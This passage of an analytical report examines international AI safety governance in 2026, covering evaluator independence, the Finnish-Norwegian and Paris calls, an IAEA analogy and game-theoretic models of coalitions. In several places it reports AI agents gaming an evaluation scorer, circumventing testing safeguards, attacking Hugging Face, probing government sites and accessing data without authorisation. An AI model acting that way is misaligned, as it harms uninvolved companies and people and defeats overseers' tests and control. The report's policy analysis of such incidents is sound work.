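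The Hugging Face incident supports his argument, because the attacked company and the developer responsible for the agents at first understood the events differently. Detailed plans in the registry could help an attacker, so some would have to stay confidential. Companies would also resist commitments that limit their choices in a crisis. Besides the bonds that companies would forfeit for inaction, Mengesha suggests rewards such as access to public computing resources. An international registry would need an authority that both American and Chinese companies trusted with their plans.

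### Who should write the rules

Critics object that the companies are regulating themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but does not want the winner of that competition to set the pace. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect large developers from newcomers. Amodei's proposal could be both sincere and profitable, so neither objection settles whether the risks are real, but both are good reasons not to let Anthropic decide the details.

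The best defence of the companies' role is that only they can test the newest models early. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and METR could not have measured the acceleration at Anthropic from released models. The companies' engineers also understand the training methods that a useful test must account for.

Testing AI models before release depends on developers' permission as much as on expertise. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart have tested models before release, and a law could require developers to let them do so. Even with that access, government testers would still face the same scientific limits as the companies and could have trouble interpreting their results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if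 an AI model is safe*, 2026).

Outside evaluators are a compromise, but their independence varies. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, already runs a joint business group with the company, and Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though The American Conservative points out that a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president.

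Amodei compared his evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors work for public authorities with legal powers, and a bank cannot choose them or send them away. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and negotiate what each may see.

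## The Finnish-Norwegian and Paris calls of 2026

Twice in the autumn of 2026, groups of governments called for outside checks that AI developers could not arrange to suit themselves. On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published a call for control of frontier AI, which 20 other leaders also signed. On 9 November, President Macron gathered governments and AI companies for the Paris Call. Neither Finland nor Norway has a leading AI developer or makes advanced AI chips, and France has little leverage over the American laboratories.

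### The incidents behind the September call

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 had shown the danger in practice. METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined in, and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer in their cyber evaluation worked rather than steal the answers. An agent with a harmless-looking goal, such as a good test score, could therefore damage a company that had not agreed to take part in the test.

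*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", but names no company. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) took this to mean Hugging Face, though the description fits Anthropic's incidents equally well. Leaving out company names probably made the call easier for leaders to sign.

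According to Anews, Støre said that he and Stubb were responding to concerns that people at AI companies had raised. Amodei's essay on pacing had appeared nine days earlier. Norwegian researchers disagreed about the specific risks and about how fast AI was developing.

More cases became public during the autumn. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. SecurityWeek reported that Spanish regulators had described an agent that logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and accessed personal data. In November an attack forced services of Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

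The right remedy depends on the kind of incident. Restricting who can use AI helps prevent misuse, in which a person uses it as a tool for an attack, but screening customers would do nothing about loss of control. The Hugging Face attack was closer to loss of control than to misuse, although OpenAI does not appear to have lost the ability to stop its agents.

### Twenty-two signatures

The 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, with Finland's president and prime minister both signing. InfoCom counted 22 countries, so later reports of "more than 20" supporters may not mean that others had joined. Eleven of the 20 countries are in Europe. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

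The leaders made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
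3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

The leaders asked companies for "mandatory" testing, but only a law can make testing mandatory for all companies. Schwab and colleagues found almost no such law outside the EU, so several leaders were probably asking companies to accept a duty that the leaders' own countries had not yet put into law.

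The second request gave countries such as Kenya and South Africa a reason to sign, as did the leaders' promise to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in countries' access to AI's benefits.

The organisers chose not to ask for a pause or a slowdown, according to InfoCom. Støre came close to asking for one in the President of the Republic of Finland's press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), where he said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. The text that the other leaders signed does not include that statement, so a government could support the call without taking a position on Amodei's proposal.

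Stubb and Støre had no chips or market access to offer, and they got 20 signatures largely by making the text easy to sign. Leaders adopted it during the UN General Assembly's busiest week, so they did not have to travel to a special summit, and they did not have to accept any particular institution. This was entrepreneurial leadership in Young's terms, because Stubb and Støre framed the problem when many governments were already worried and wrote a text that willing leaders could accept.

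Britain, France, Italy and Poland were missing from the first list. France chaired the Security Council that month and held its own AI meeting there two days later, which may have affected its decision. France was not hostile to the call, since Macron's guests praised it in the Paris text on 9 November as part of the groundwork for their own.

### An atomic agency for AI

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. According to InfoCom, Stubb told Politico that he personally would like a similar body within the UN system, but he left its form open because some governments have reservations about the UN. He hopes the United States and China will eventually join and thinks some safeguards would serve both countries' interests.

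The comparison is useful because the IAEA does all three things that the leaders want.

| Function | How the IAEA does it | What frontier AI lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Set standards | Publishes safety standards, which many countries apply through their own laws | Agreed tests for dangerous abilities and agreed limits |
| Enable verification | Inspectors check declared nuclear material, take samples, and use seals and cameras | A right to inspect laboratories, most of them American or Chinese |
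| Convene states | A board of 35 countries meets to discuss inspectors' findings and can refer a case to the Security Council | An international duty to report that a model has crossed a threshold |

The comparison is weakest on which countries to inspect. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian facilities they choose. An AI agency would need to focus on the United States and China, where most frontier models are, because even thorough inspections of countries such as Finland and Kenya would achieve very little.

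Thresholds would also be harder to apply to AI. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount that could make a bomb, and inspectors can weigh plutonium. An AI threshold would depend on an uncertain test score. If the threshold were a 20% success rate and a model succeeded in 24% of attempts, testers would need about 440 attempts before the whole 95% confidence interval lay above the threshold. With fewer attempts, the developer's government could argue that the model might not have crossed it. The members would have to agree in advance on how many attempts testers must make and how to treat a borderline result.

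Someone would also have to tell the agency about the score. If the model existed only inside an American laboratory and the United States was not a member, nobody would be obliged to report the score. Members could test the model once it was on sale in their own countries, but by then a meeting might come too late to affect the release.

Still, some of the institution's work could start without inspectors. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted an IAEA convention that requires states to notify others of nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders. Both the Soviet Union and the United States signed it. A similar convention for AI incidents would be much less intrusive than inspecting laboratories. However, Chernobyl had contaminated many countries before governments adopted the convention, while the Hugging Face attack mostly affected companies.

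### From Evian to Paris

France began working on its own text before the September call. A G7 document from 2026 set out plans for talks under the French presidency with members of the institutes' network and the OECD. On 17 June, at the G7 leaders' summit in Evian, heads of government met AI company chiefs. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the Paris meeting as a continuation of those contacts.

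Macron was paying more attention to safety than he had at his Paris summit in February 2025. In October 2026 he devoted a whole meeting of France's defence council to AI, according to Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*. In an interview published on the day of the Paris Call, he said he and his partners were creating "the beginning of a regulation" of frontier AI, and that he would push for European rules and for the Americans and Canadians to follow. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) adds that AI companies were about to sign a separate charter on children, under which outsiders would examine models before children could use them.

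The Paris Call is less ambitious than Macron's interview, and in some respects less ambitious than the September call.

| Subject | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment | A common evaluation framework; developers help independent experts evaluate their models |
| Test results | No specific provision | Non-sensitive results in a standard format and a public repository |
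| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Stronger early warnings and notification; secure channels for whistleblowers |
| Shutting a system down | General principle of human control | Developers set up ways to do it |
| Liability | No specific provision | Governments clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including across borders |
| New institution | Explore one with three functions | Study a mechanism for international cooperation |

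The wording on testing probably differs because of who signed. Stubb and Støre could ask for mandatory testing because no company had to agree to their text. Macron wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to sign his, and companies are more willing to promise cooperation than to endorse a legal duty.

The public repository is the most practical new idea. If institutes in Ottawa and Singapore published results for the same model in the same format, a regulator elsewhere could easily see that one had used more computing power. At present the regulator might have to compare two long reports written in different terms. But the signatories will publish only non-sensitive results, which excludes much of what governments most want to know about biological weapons and cyberattacks. Sensitive results will need other channels, such as agreements that let two governments exchange classified information. France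 and Canada announced one in June, during Mark Carney's visit to Paris (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026).

The whistleblower channels address a real difficulty, since employees often know about a problem long before any outsider. A Norwegian channel could keep an OpenAI engineer's name secret, but if the company learned it anyway, Norwegian law could hardly protect someone working in California. The channels would be more useful if the countries where frontier developers employ most of their staff set them up too.

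### Who attended and who signed

Ten governments were at the Paris meeting, and six of them signed, namely France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United States, which was represented by its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did not. Macron nevertheless wrote afterwards that he had secured "commitments from everyone", as NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) translates it.

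All five guests that signed the Paris Call had already signed the September call, and none of the four that declined had. Macron's meeting added France and ten companies, but it therefore won over no hesitant governments.

Fifteen countries that had backed Stubb and Støre, including Germany, Australia and Singapore, were not on the French list of participants. Nor was the EU, which has the most detailed law on the subject, as Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) pointed out. Their absence is weak evidence of their views. Jiji Press' *高市首相、ＡＩ対応で国際連携呼び掛け* (2026) reported that Japan was notified of the Monday meeting only in the second half of the previous week, which left governments very little time to consult their ministries about a text.

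Japan was the most open about its decision. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, said on 10 November that his government was still considering its response and did not want to prejudge any particular approach, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). Unless Japan later changed its mind, the nine-country Dutch list, which includes Japan, therefore appears to show participants rather than signatories. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the meeting that she shared the goal of safe frontier AI but that there were various ways to reach it, including different forms of oversight. She also promoted the Hiroshima process and said that Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon. A government with its own process and summit plans has less reason to adopt someone else's text at short notice.

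Britain gave no reason in the UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). Burnham thanked Macron, offered AISI's expertise and turned to his plans for the G20. He is unlikely to have objected to most of the substance, because the Paris Call already contained most of the guardrails he proposed three weeks later. He more likely wanted to keep his options open until 2027 and avoid irritating Washington. In September he had announced a partnership with the United States to defend critical infrastructure with AI, according to klaipeda.diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*.

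The American absence fits the administration's opposition to global rules. The same explanation does not fit China, whose ambassador had asked for stronger regulation at the Security Council in September. The Élysée's list of heads of state and government includes no Chinese leader, and China may not have been invited. If Macron left China out, he made the meeting easier for American companies to attend but lost the chance to get China's signature, which Britain had obtained at Bletchley.

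### Ten companies, two of them at home

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the ten companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Executives from only seven companies attended the meeting, so at least three of the ten signed but sent no executive. Several of the ten are far from the frontier. Synthesia, for example, makes videos with artificial presenters.

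Only Mistral and Cohere have their headquarters in countries that signed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face are American, Synthesia is British and Sakana is Japanese, and all three governments declined to sign. Persuading these companies to promise what their own governments would not was an achievement for Macron, but the six governments that signed have little direct authority over most of the companies whose promises matter. France, Finland and the Netherlands can act through the EU's AI Act, while Canada, Norway and Bahrain have to rely mainly on persuasion.

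Google and Meta did not sign. Meta's absence is unsurprising because it had also refused the EU's code of practice. Google's absence is harder to explain because it has accepted the Seoul commitments, the EU code and the White House Accord, which together cover many of the same points. It may have seen little benefit in a fourth text, or may have wanted more than a few days to examine it. The public repository will be much less useful if it contains no results for Google's models.

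### Whether the Paris Call has teeth

CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, complained that the Paris Call is too weak. Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. A company that tests its model and publishes the result can therefore release the model, however bad the result, without violating the Call. BetaKit also wrote that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

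The French presidency promotes the declaration as the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. That is true only in a narrow sense, because companies had already made joint promises in Seoul, and those included setting thresholds, which the Paris Call does not. The Paris Call is new in that governments and companies made promises in the same document, so each side can ask the other what it has done. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" on transparency, incident reporting and verification, but attaches no date to that phrase.

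CeSIA's criticism applies more to the developers' promise of stronger internal oversight than to promises outsiders can easily check, such as the repository and the whistleblower channels. A shutdown mechanism falls in between, because a company can demonstrate one on a server in its own building, but that would not show that it works on an agent that has copied itself elsewhere.

In November 2026 France promised its partners better early warnings, but its own record on incident reporting is not encouraging. NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, required member states to change their laws by October 2024. The French bill to implement it would oblige about 15,000 organisations to give warning of an incident within 24 hours, and might also cover companies that develop AI tools. In July 2026 the European Commission took France to court for missing the deadline. In October the National Assembly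 removed the bill from its agenda the day before the debate, Clubic reported.

By early December there was more discussion than implementation. On 13 November, four days after the Paris Call, the leaders of the 27 EU countries met in Dublin for their first summit on AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, spoke to them, and Estonia and Finland pressed for new EU action on the risks, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026).

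Burnham signed neither call but has gone furthest in setting up something new. He spoke to Amodei and Demis Hassabis on 28 November and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street. AISI told him in its letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. If that is right, a common evaluation framework would help governments notice a problem but would not give them a way to fix it.

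### Whether middle powers can lead

The campaign group ControlAI wants Canada, a middle power, to go well beyond these two calls and negotiate an international ban on developing superintelligence, with a "trust but verify" system to check compliance. More than 30 Canadian MPs and senators from several parties supported the campaign when it began, according to AI Governance Tracker.

Canada is a plausible host for such talks. It belongs to the G7, the G20 and the institutes' network, it is home to Bengio and Hinton, and it signed both the September call and the Paris Call. But Carney has not asked for a ban, and he reportedly accepted at Evian that the United States could lead a coalition. Canada's economy also depends heavily on the United States, and organising other countries against American policy could damage it. A ban would require inspectors in Californian laboratories, and Canada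 has no way to get them in.

A different proposal is for middle powers to build advanced AI themselves. In November 2025 the Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented a blueprint by Bengio, CeSIA and researchers in Britain, Germany, Sweden and France for developing AI multinationally. They want countries to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent, because a few companies and states control most of the capability. If the partners had their own strong model, they could test it without a foreign company's permission and would lose less if Washington cut off access again.

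The obvious difficulty is cost. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told reporters in Dublin that European technological sovereignty would need at least €500 billion, though AI models are only part of that. The partners would probably train on Nvidia chips, so they would still need American export licences. If a shared laboratory reached the frontier, it would also add a competitor to the race that many of its supporters want to slow down. Its advocates can reply that governments could agree on strict safeguards for a laboratory they own, but those governments would also be under pressure to show results for their money.

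Anton Leicht, who doubts that Europe can steer frontier developers, also thinks that safety advocates misjudge the interests and leverage of middle powers. The Dublin summit gives some support to his view of their interests. Von der Leyen, who had signed the September call, asked Europe to "accelerate" its use of AI, and Macron wanted it to invest more and decide faster. Many of these governments have a more immediate fear of being left behind than of losing control of a model that somebody else built. They can consistently support both safety and faster adoption, since people are more likely to adopt AI that they trust. But it is far from certain that the same leaders would support a safety rule that delayed access to the best models.

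Leicht's argument about leverage is strong for measures that require access to unreleased models and weaker for others. The Netherlands, which signed both calls, could in principle use ASML's chipmaking machines as leverage, at the risk of a confrontation with Washington. Middle powers need nobody's permission for more modest steps, such as agreeing on a format for test results, training evaluators and telling one another about incidents.

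They can also put a subject on the agenda before the great powers are ready to act. Ireland, which signed the September call, did this for nuclear non-proliferation. In 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed at the UN that countries with nuclear weapons should not pass them on and that others should not acquire them. The General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution on the subject in 1961, six years before the United States and the Soviet Union submitted their drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

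## How the coalitions formed, held and overlapped

Governments have found it easier to sign a text on AI safety than to act on one. Stubb and Støre's call had 22 signatures at its launch, but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call sets no technical thresholds and creates no agency or testing regime. The institutes' network has fewer than half as many members but has run three joint tests. The table compares all nine cases, counting a case as implementation if participants did at least part of what they agreed to do.

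| Case | Main source of power | Highest stage reached | Most important absentee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Convening, with American support at first | Implementation, in part: most of the companies that signed in Seoul published safety policies | The United States, from the 2025 text |
| Institutes' network | Convening, through shared technical work | Implementation: joint tests and a guide | China |
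| European Union | Market access, backed by law | Implementation: formal requests to developers | Meta, from the code of practice |
| Pax Silica | Chips, computing power and models | Commitment | China |
| WAICO and the US–China talks | Offers of training for WAICO; the two countries' own models for the talks | Commitment | The United States, from WAICO |
| ISO, IEC and the OECD | Convening, through trusted procedures | Implementation: certificates and company reports | Meta and the main Chinese developers, from the OECD reports |
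| United Nations | Convening, through near-universal membership | Implementation for the scientific panel; attendance for the governments' dialogue | The United States, which voted against the panel's appointment |
| AI companies | Frontier models and knowledge of them | Implementation, in part: shared warnings and embedded evaluators | Chinese developers, from the Frontier Model Forum |
| September and Paris calls | Convening | Commitment | The United States |

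Convening power and material weight have both led to implementation, but of different things. The conveners without much material weight produced test methods, certificates and scientific reports, none of which prevents a developer from releasing a model. The EU has the legal power to restrict a model but had not used it by early December. The United States was the only government in these cases that made a frontier developer withdraw models, and it did so by order.

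Every absentee in the table is the United States, China or a company based in one of them. This is partly because few people would notice the absence of a smaller country such as Portugal, but it also means that no coalition has brought together all the main owners of frontier models.

The stages are a rough measure, since a coalition can reach implementation by promising something easy. Pax Silica is also only a year old, and the Paris Call was a month old in early December. But some promises are inherently harder to keep than others, and a simple economic model shows why.

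### Why members are tempted to leave

Members of an agreement have a reason to leave if outsiders get most of its benefits for free. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) by looking for agreements that are *self-enforcing*, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

A simple version of his model has ten equal states. Each state that complies gives up 3.5 and provides every state, including itself, with a benefit of 1. For frontier AI, complying might mean holding back any model that fails an agreed safety test. This makes every country safer, but the developer's own country loses sales and some of its lead.

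A state acting alone would give up 3.5 to gain 1, so it would not comply. Members of an agreement choose what is best for the group. In a group of three, the group gains 3 from each member's compliance, which is less than the 3.5 that member gives up, so they would all stop complying. In a group of four, the group gains 4, so they all comply.

| Members of the agreement | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
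|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0, because the other three would stop complying |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | (no outsiders) | 9 |

Only the group of four is stable. If a member left, the agreement would collapse and that member would lose its 0.5. An outsider gets 4 by staying out and would get only 1.5 by joining. In a group of five or more, the rest would carry on if one member left, so each member would gain by leaving.

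Because of this instability, four members and six outsiders get a total of 26, compared with 65 if all ten complied. Barrett also found that agreements with many members hold mainly when there is little to gain from them. If each state gave up 8.5 by complying instead of 3.5, nine states would stay in, but even full compliance would give each state only 1.5.

### Standards that reward adoption

A compatibility standard creates a different incentive because its benefits go only to those who use it. Suppose ten states are considering a common format for test results. Adopting it costs a state 1.8 in new software and training, and brings a benefit of 0.5 for every other state that has adopted it, because the two states can then compare results. A state that doesn't adopt the format has no costs or benefits.

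If three states have adopted the format, a fourth would gain 1.5 but give up 1.8 by joining, so it stays out. If four have adopted it, a fifth gains 2.0 and comes out 0.2 ahead. A sixth comes out further ahead, and once all ten have adopted the format, each is 2.7 ahead and has no reason to leave.

A standard is hard to start because, with only four adopters, each loses 0.3 and would rather drop out unless it expects a fifth to join. Here it needs five adopters to spread on its own, whereas an agreement in Barrett's model can keep at most four members.

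A convener can solve this second problem even if it has no chips or market access to offer. It can persuade five states to adopt the format at the same time, or collect promises that take effect only when five states have made them. Other states then have their own reasons to join.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a similar approach to incident reports in October 2026, after Stubb and Støre hosted an online meeting of leaders to follow up on their call. He proposed that interested countries begin with a pilot programme for sharing information securely before moving to a wider framework, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. He wanted the reporting to cover near misses that caused no harm, as in aviation.

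Gathering a first group does much less to solve Barrett's problem. If nine governments agree to hold back unsafe models, each of them can still gain 2.5 by leaving the work to the other eight. Someone has to offer members a reward worth more than that, or impose an equivalent penalty on outsiders. Someone also has to verify compliance, because a state that can cheat unnoticed will collect the reward without holding back its unsafe models.

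Incident reporting involves both problems. Governments that agree on a common form all benefit from using it, but a company that fills it in honestly may embarrass itself while its competitors learn from its mistake. Although a pilot can show whether the form works, it cannot by itself make a company report an incident that nobody else has noticed.

Rules on containing AI agents are closer to Barrett's case. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious security incidents. They wanted developers to cut frontier models off from outside networks at first, and argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The comparison with Barrett's case holds if containment mostly protects people other than the developer.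 Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who did not sign, has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. If he is right, a developer that fixes those failures also avoids lawsuits and damage to its own systems, so it has a stronger reason to act without a treaty.

Turobov and colleagues consider capacity-building the enforcement mechanism in the regional forums they studied, because members help one another comply instead of punishing those that fail. This can work well when a government lacks trained testers or money, but it would do little about one that can comply and expects to gain by letting others go first.

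### How the Montreal Protocol used trade

The Montreal Protocol, the most successful environmental treaty, changed the incentives that Barrett's model describes. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it in 1987 to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A country that stayed out could still benefit from a healthier ozone layer, but the protocol banned members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett attributes much of the protocol's success to these trade restrictions.

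Suppose the ten-state model includes a trade penalty, so that each member's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.4. An outsider facing four members loses 1.6 and is left with 2.4, which is still better than the 1.5 it would get by joining. With seven members, it would get 4.2 outside and 4.5 inside, so it joins. The ninth and tenth states have even more reason to follow. A convener could not solve the problem without the penalty, but with it only needs to assemble a large enough first group.

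The Montreal Protocol also dealt with the danger of going first by taking effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-depleting substances it controlled. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes, and China and India joined within the next two years. Every UN member now belongs to the protocol.

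Advanced chips could play a similar role for AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Controlling access to chips would both reward members and penalise outsiders. Members would keep a register of chips, track who held them and carry out random audits.

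The concentrated supply chain for AI chips makes this more practical. Belfield notes that many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies, while at least six manufacturers make each type of equipment covered by the main nuclear export-control group. His plan assumes that AI progress will continue to depend on computing power. If developers learn to train dangerous models on far fewer chips, the penalty will be much weaker.

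The comparison with the Montreal Protocol fails because the United States wanted an ozone treaty but opposes global rules on AI. It has more control over chips than any other government and uses access to them to build supply-chain partnerships instead. The companies' positions also differ. DuPont, the American company that was the largest producer of ozone-depleting chemicals, could develop and sell substitutes. Frontier AI developers have no safer product that would preserve their lead if they held back their best models.

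The second difference is that scientists can measure the banned chemicals in the air. When emissions of one of them rose unexpectedly after 2012, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Inspectors could not detect a secret training run this way and would have to look for it in data centres.

Finally, a country gained no military advantage from making ozone-destroying refrigerants while its rivals stopped. Governments think AI may offer such an advantage, so the temptation to leave an AI coalition could far outweigh the threat of losing trade.

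### Two states with most of the models

Developers in the United States and China build most of the leading AI models, so treating the ten states as equal describes frontier AI poorly. A more realistic version gives those two states most of the influence over the outcome. Suppose that each of them, by complying, gives every state a benefit of 4, while each of the other eight gives every state only 0.25. Compliance by all eight would then give every state a total benefit of only 2.

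The main weakness of a safety coalition without either of the two leading AI nations is that it cannot hold back models its members don't have. The members can still adopt a common test, and may be safer because of it. BetaKit likewise questioned how effective the Paris Call can be without broader support, especially from those two nations.

An agreement between the two looks more promising in the unequal version. If each loses 7 by complying, neither would act alone, but together they would each receive 8 and come out 1 ahead. Each also knows that the other would stop if it left, whereas a member of a larger group can leave and rely on the rest to continue. The other eight states would benefit without complying.

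Verification would still be essential, because a state that secretly ignored the deal while the other complied would get 4 instead of 1. But if one of the two valued its technological lead so highly that complying meant giving up 9, it would lose by joining even if the other kept every promise. President Trump has said he does not want to get in the way of America's lead, so his government may well value it that highly.

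The models also leave out the role of companies, which do most of the complying, often where governments cannot see it, and the fact that states deal with one another year after year. A state that breaks an AI agreement may be worse off in a later negotiation on something else. Nobody knows how much states would really gain or lose from an agreement either. The numbers show how the incentives work but do not predict how many governments would sign a particular text.

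States can also join more than one group. If two rival formats for test results have five adopters each, every adopter has a net benefit of only 0.2. For a state that then adopts the second format as well, doing so subtracts another 1.8 but adds 2.5, because the state can compare results with five more partners. It gains 0.7 overall. Belonging to overlapping groups can therefore benefit a state even when the groups duplicate some of each other's work.

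Turobov and colleagues find that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations deals with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at the same time so that no single power dominates. They call this "multi-alignment".

### Who belongs to which coalition

Four of the coalitions have published lists of members or signatories that are easy to compare: the institutes' network, the Finnish and Norwegian call of September 2026, the Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration. The President of Finland lists 20 countries and the European Commission for the September call. Together, the four launch lists contain 28 countries and the EU, if the Commission and the EU are counted as one participant.

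| Coalitions | Members in common at launch |
|---|---|
| Institutes' network and September call | Australia, Canada, EU, Kenya, Singapore |
| Institutes' network and Paris Call | Canada, France |
| Institutes' network and San Francisco Declaration | Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| September call and Paris Call | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
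| September call and San Francisco Declaration | Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| Paris Call and San Francisco Declaration | None |

Australia, Canada and Singapore each appear on three lists, 12 participants appear on two, 14 appear on only one, and China appears on none. All ten members of the institutes' network also belong to at least one of the other groups, so it is the best-connected of the four groups.

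The Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration have no government in common, but half of the governments that signed in Paris had ties to Pax Silica, the American initiative. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) had already listed Finland, the Netherlands and Norway among its members in June. These three governments may not have been invited to San Francisco, but their membership in Pax Silica makes the two groups look less like rival blocs.

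Later signatures could change the picture further:

- Nine more countries joined the September call soon after its launch, according to The Independent Singapore, which does not name them. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) listed Britain, France, India and Japan among those missing at the start. If any of them has since joined, the overlaps are larger than the table shows.
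- Jacob Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the San Francisco Declaration the following week, according to a Financial Times report relayed in UA.News' *US and nine countries sign declaration on AI supply chain security*. It is unclear whether they did. If the Dutch signed, the two November texts would share a government after all.
- The Dutch government's list for the Paris Call would put Britain and Japan in both November texts, but it more likely shows who took part. It also leaves out Sakana AI, one of the ten companies that signed, which a later and fuller list would be unlikely to do.

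### Shared membership and brokerage

A government that belongs to two coalitions can carry information between them. Evidence that it acted as a broker would have to show that it passed on something specific, such as a test result, a warning or a draft proposal, that the other coalition would not otherwise have had. There is no such evidence for Australia, Canada or Singapore in these four coalitions.

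The wording of the Paris Call shows how hard it is to prove that a country carried ideas from one coalition to another. The text reproduced by the Government of the Netherlands recognises that the institutes' network can make test methods and results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions. The September call had asked for countries in all regions to have access to trusted evaluation. Canada belongs to the network and signed both calls, so it could have linked the two ideas. But France, the host in Paris, also belongs to the network and could have written the passage without Canada's help.

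Near misses are a similar case. Twelve days after Wong published his proposal, the signatories in Paris recognised the value of sharing information about serious incidents and other "precursor signals of serious harm". Singapore was not on the French list of participants, but Finland and Norway, which had hosted the October meeting, both signed in Paris. Either could have passed the idea on, though it was already in circulation. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh had included near-miss sharing among the indicators for an assessment that used information up to the end of August.

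No single government can control what passes between these groups, because their members have too many other ways to reach each other. A Canadian official can speak to American and Japanese testers through the institutes' network, and a Finnish official can speak to Australia or Singapore through the September call. Officials can also talk by telephone or through their embassies. A list of members doesn't show whose judgement the others trust.

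The most important gap is between China and the coalitions its rivals belong to. Kazakhstan signed the September call and belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, so it has formal links to all sides. But it has no institute in the network, and nothing suggests that it has carried proposals between Washington and Beijing. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group of contributors is a more plausible channel for technical knowledge, since it brings together Chinese companies and European AI safety specialists.

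Washington and Beijing may not need a broker for urgent matters. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that they have so far communicated about AI incidents mostly through direct contact between senior officials. A middle power might still help write definitions that both could accept, though the two governments could also do this directly.

### Why the network held and the Paris summit split

All ten founding members still had institutes in the network in July 2026, when UK AISI reported on the network's meeting in Seoul. By contrast, the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration in Paris in February 2025. Comparing the two cases helps test five common explanations of why coalitions last.

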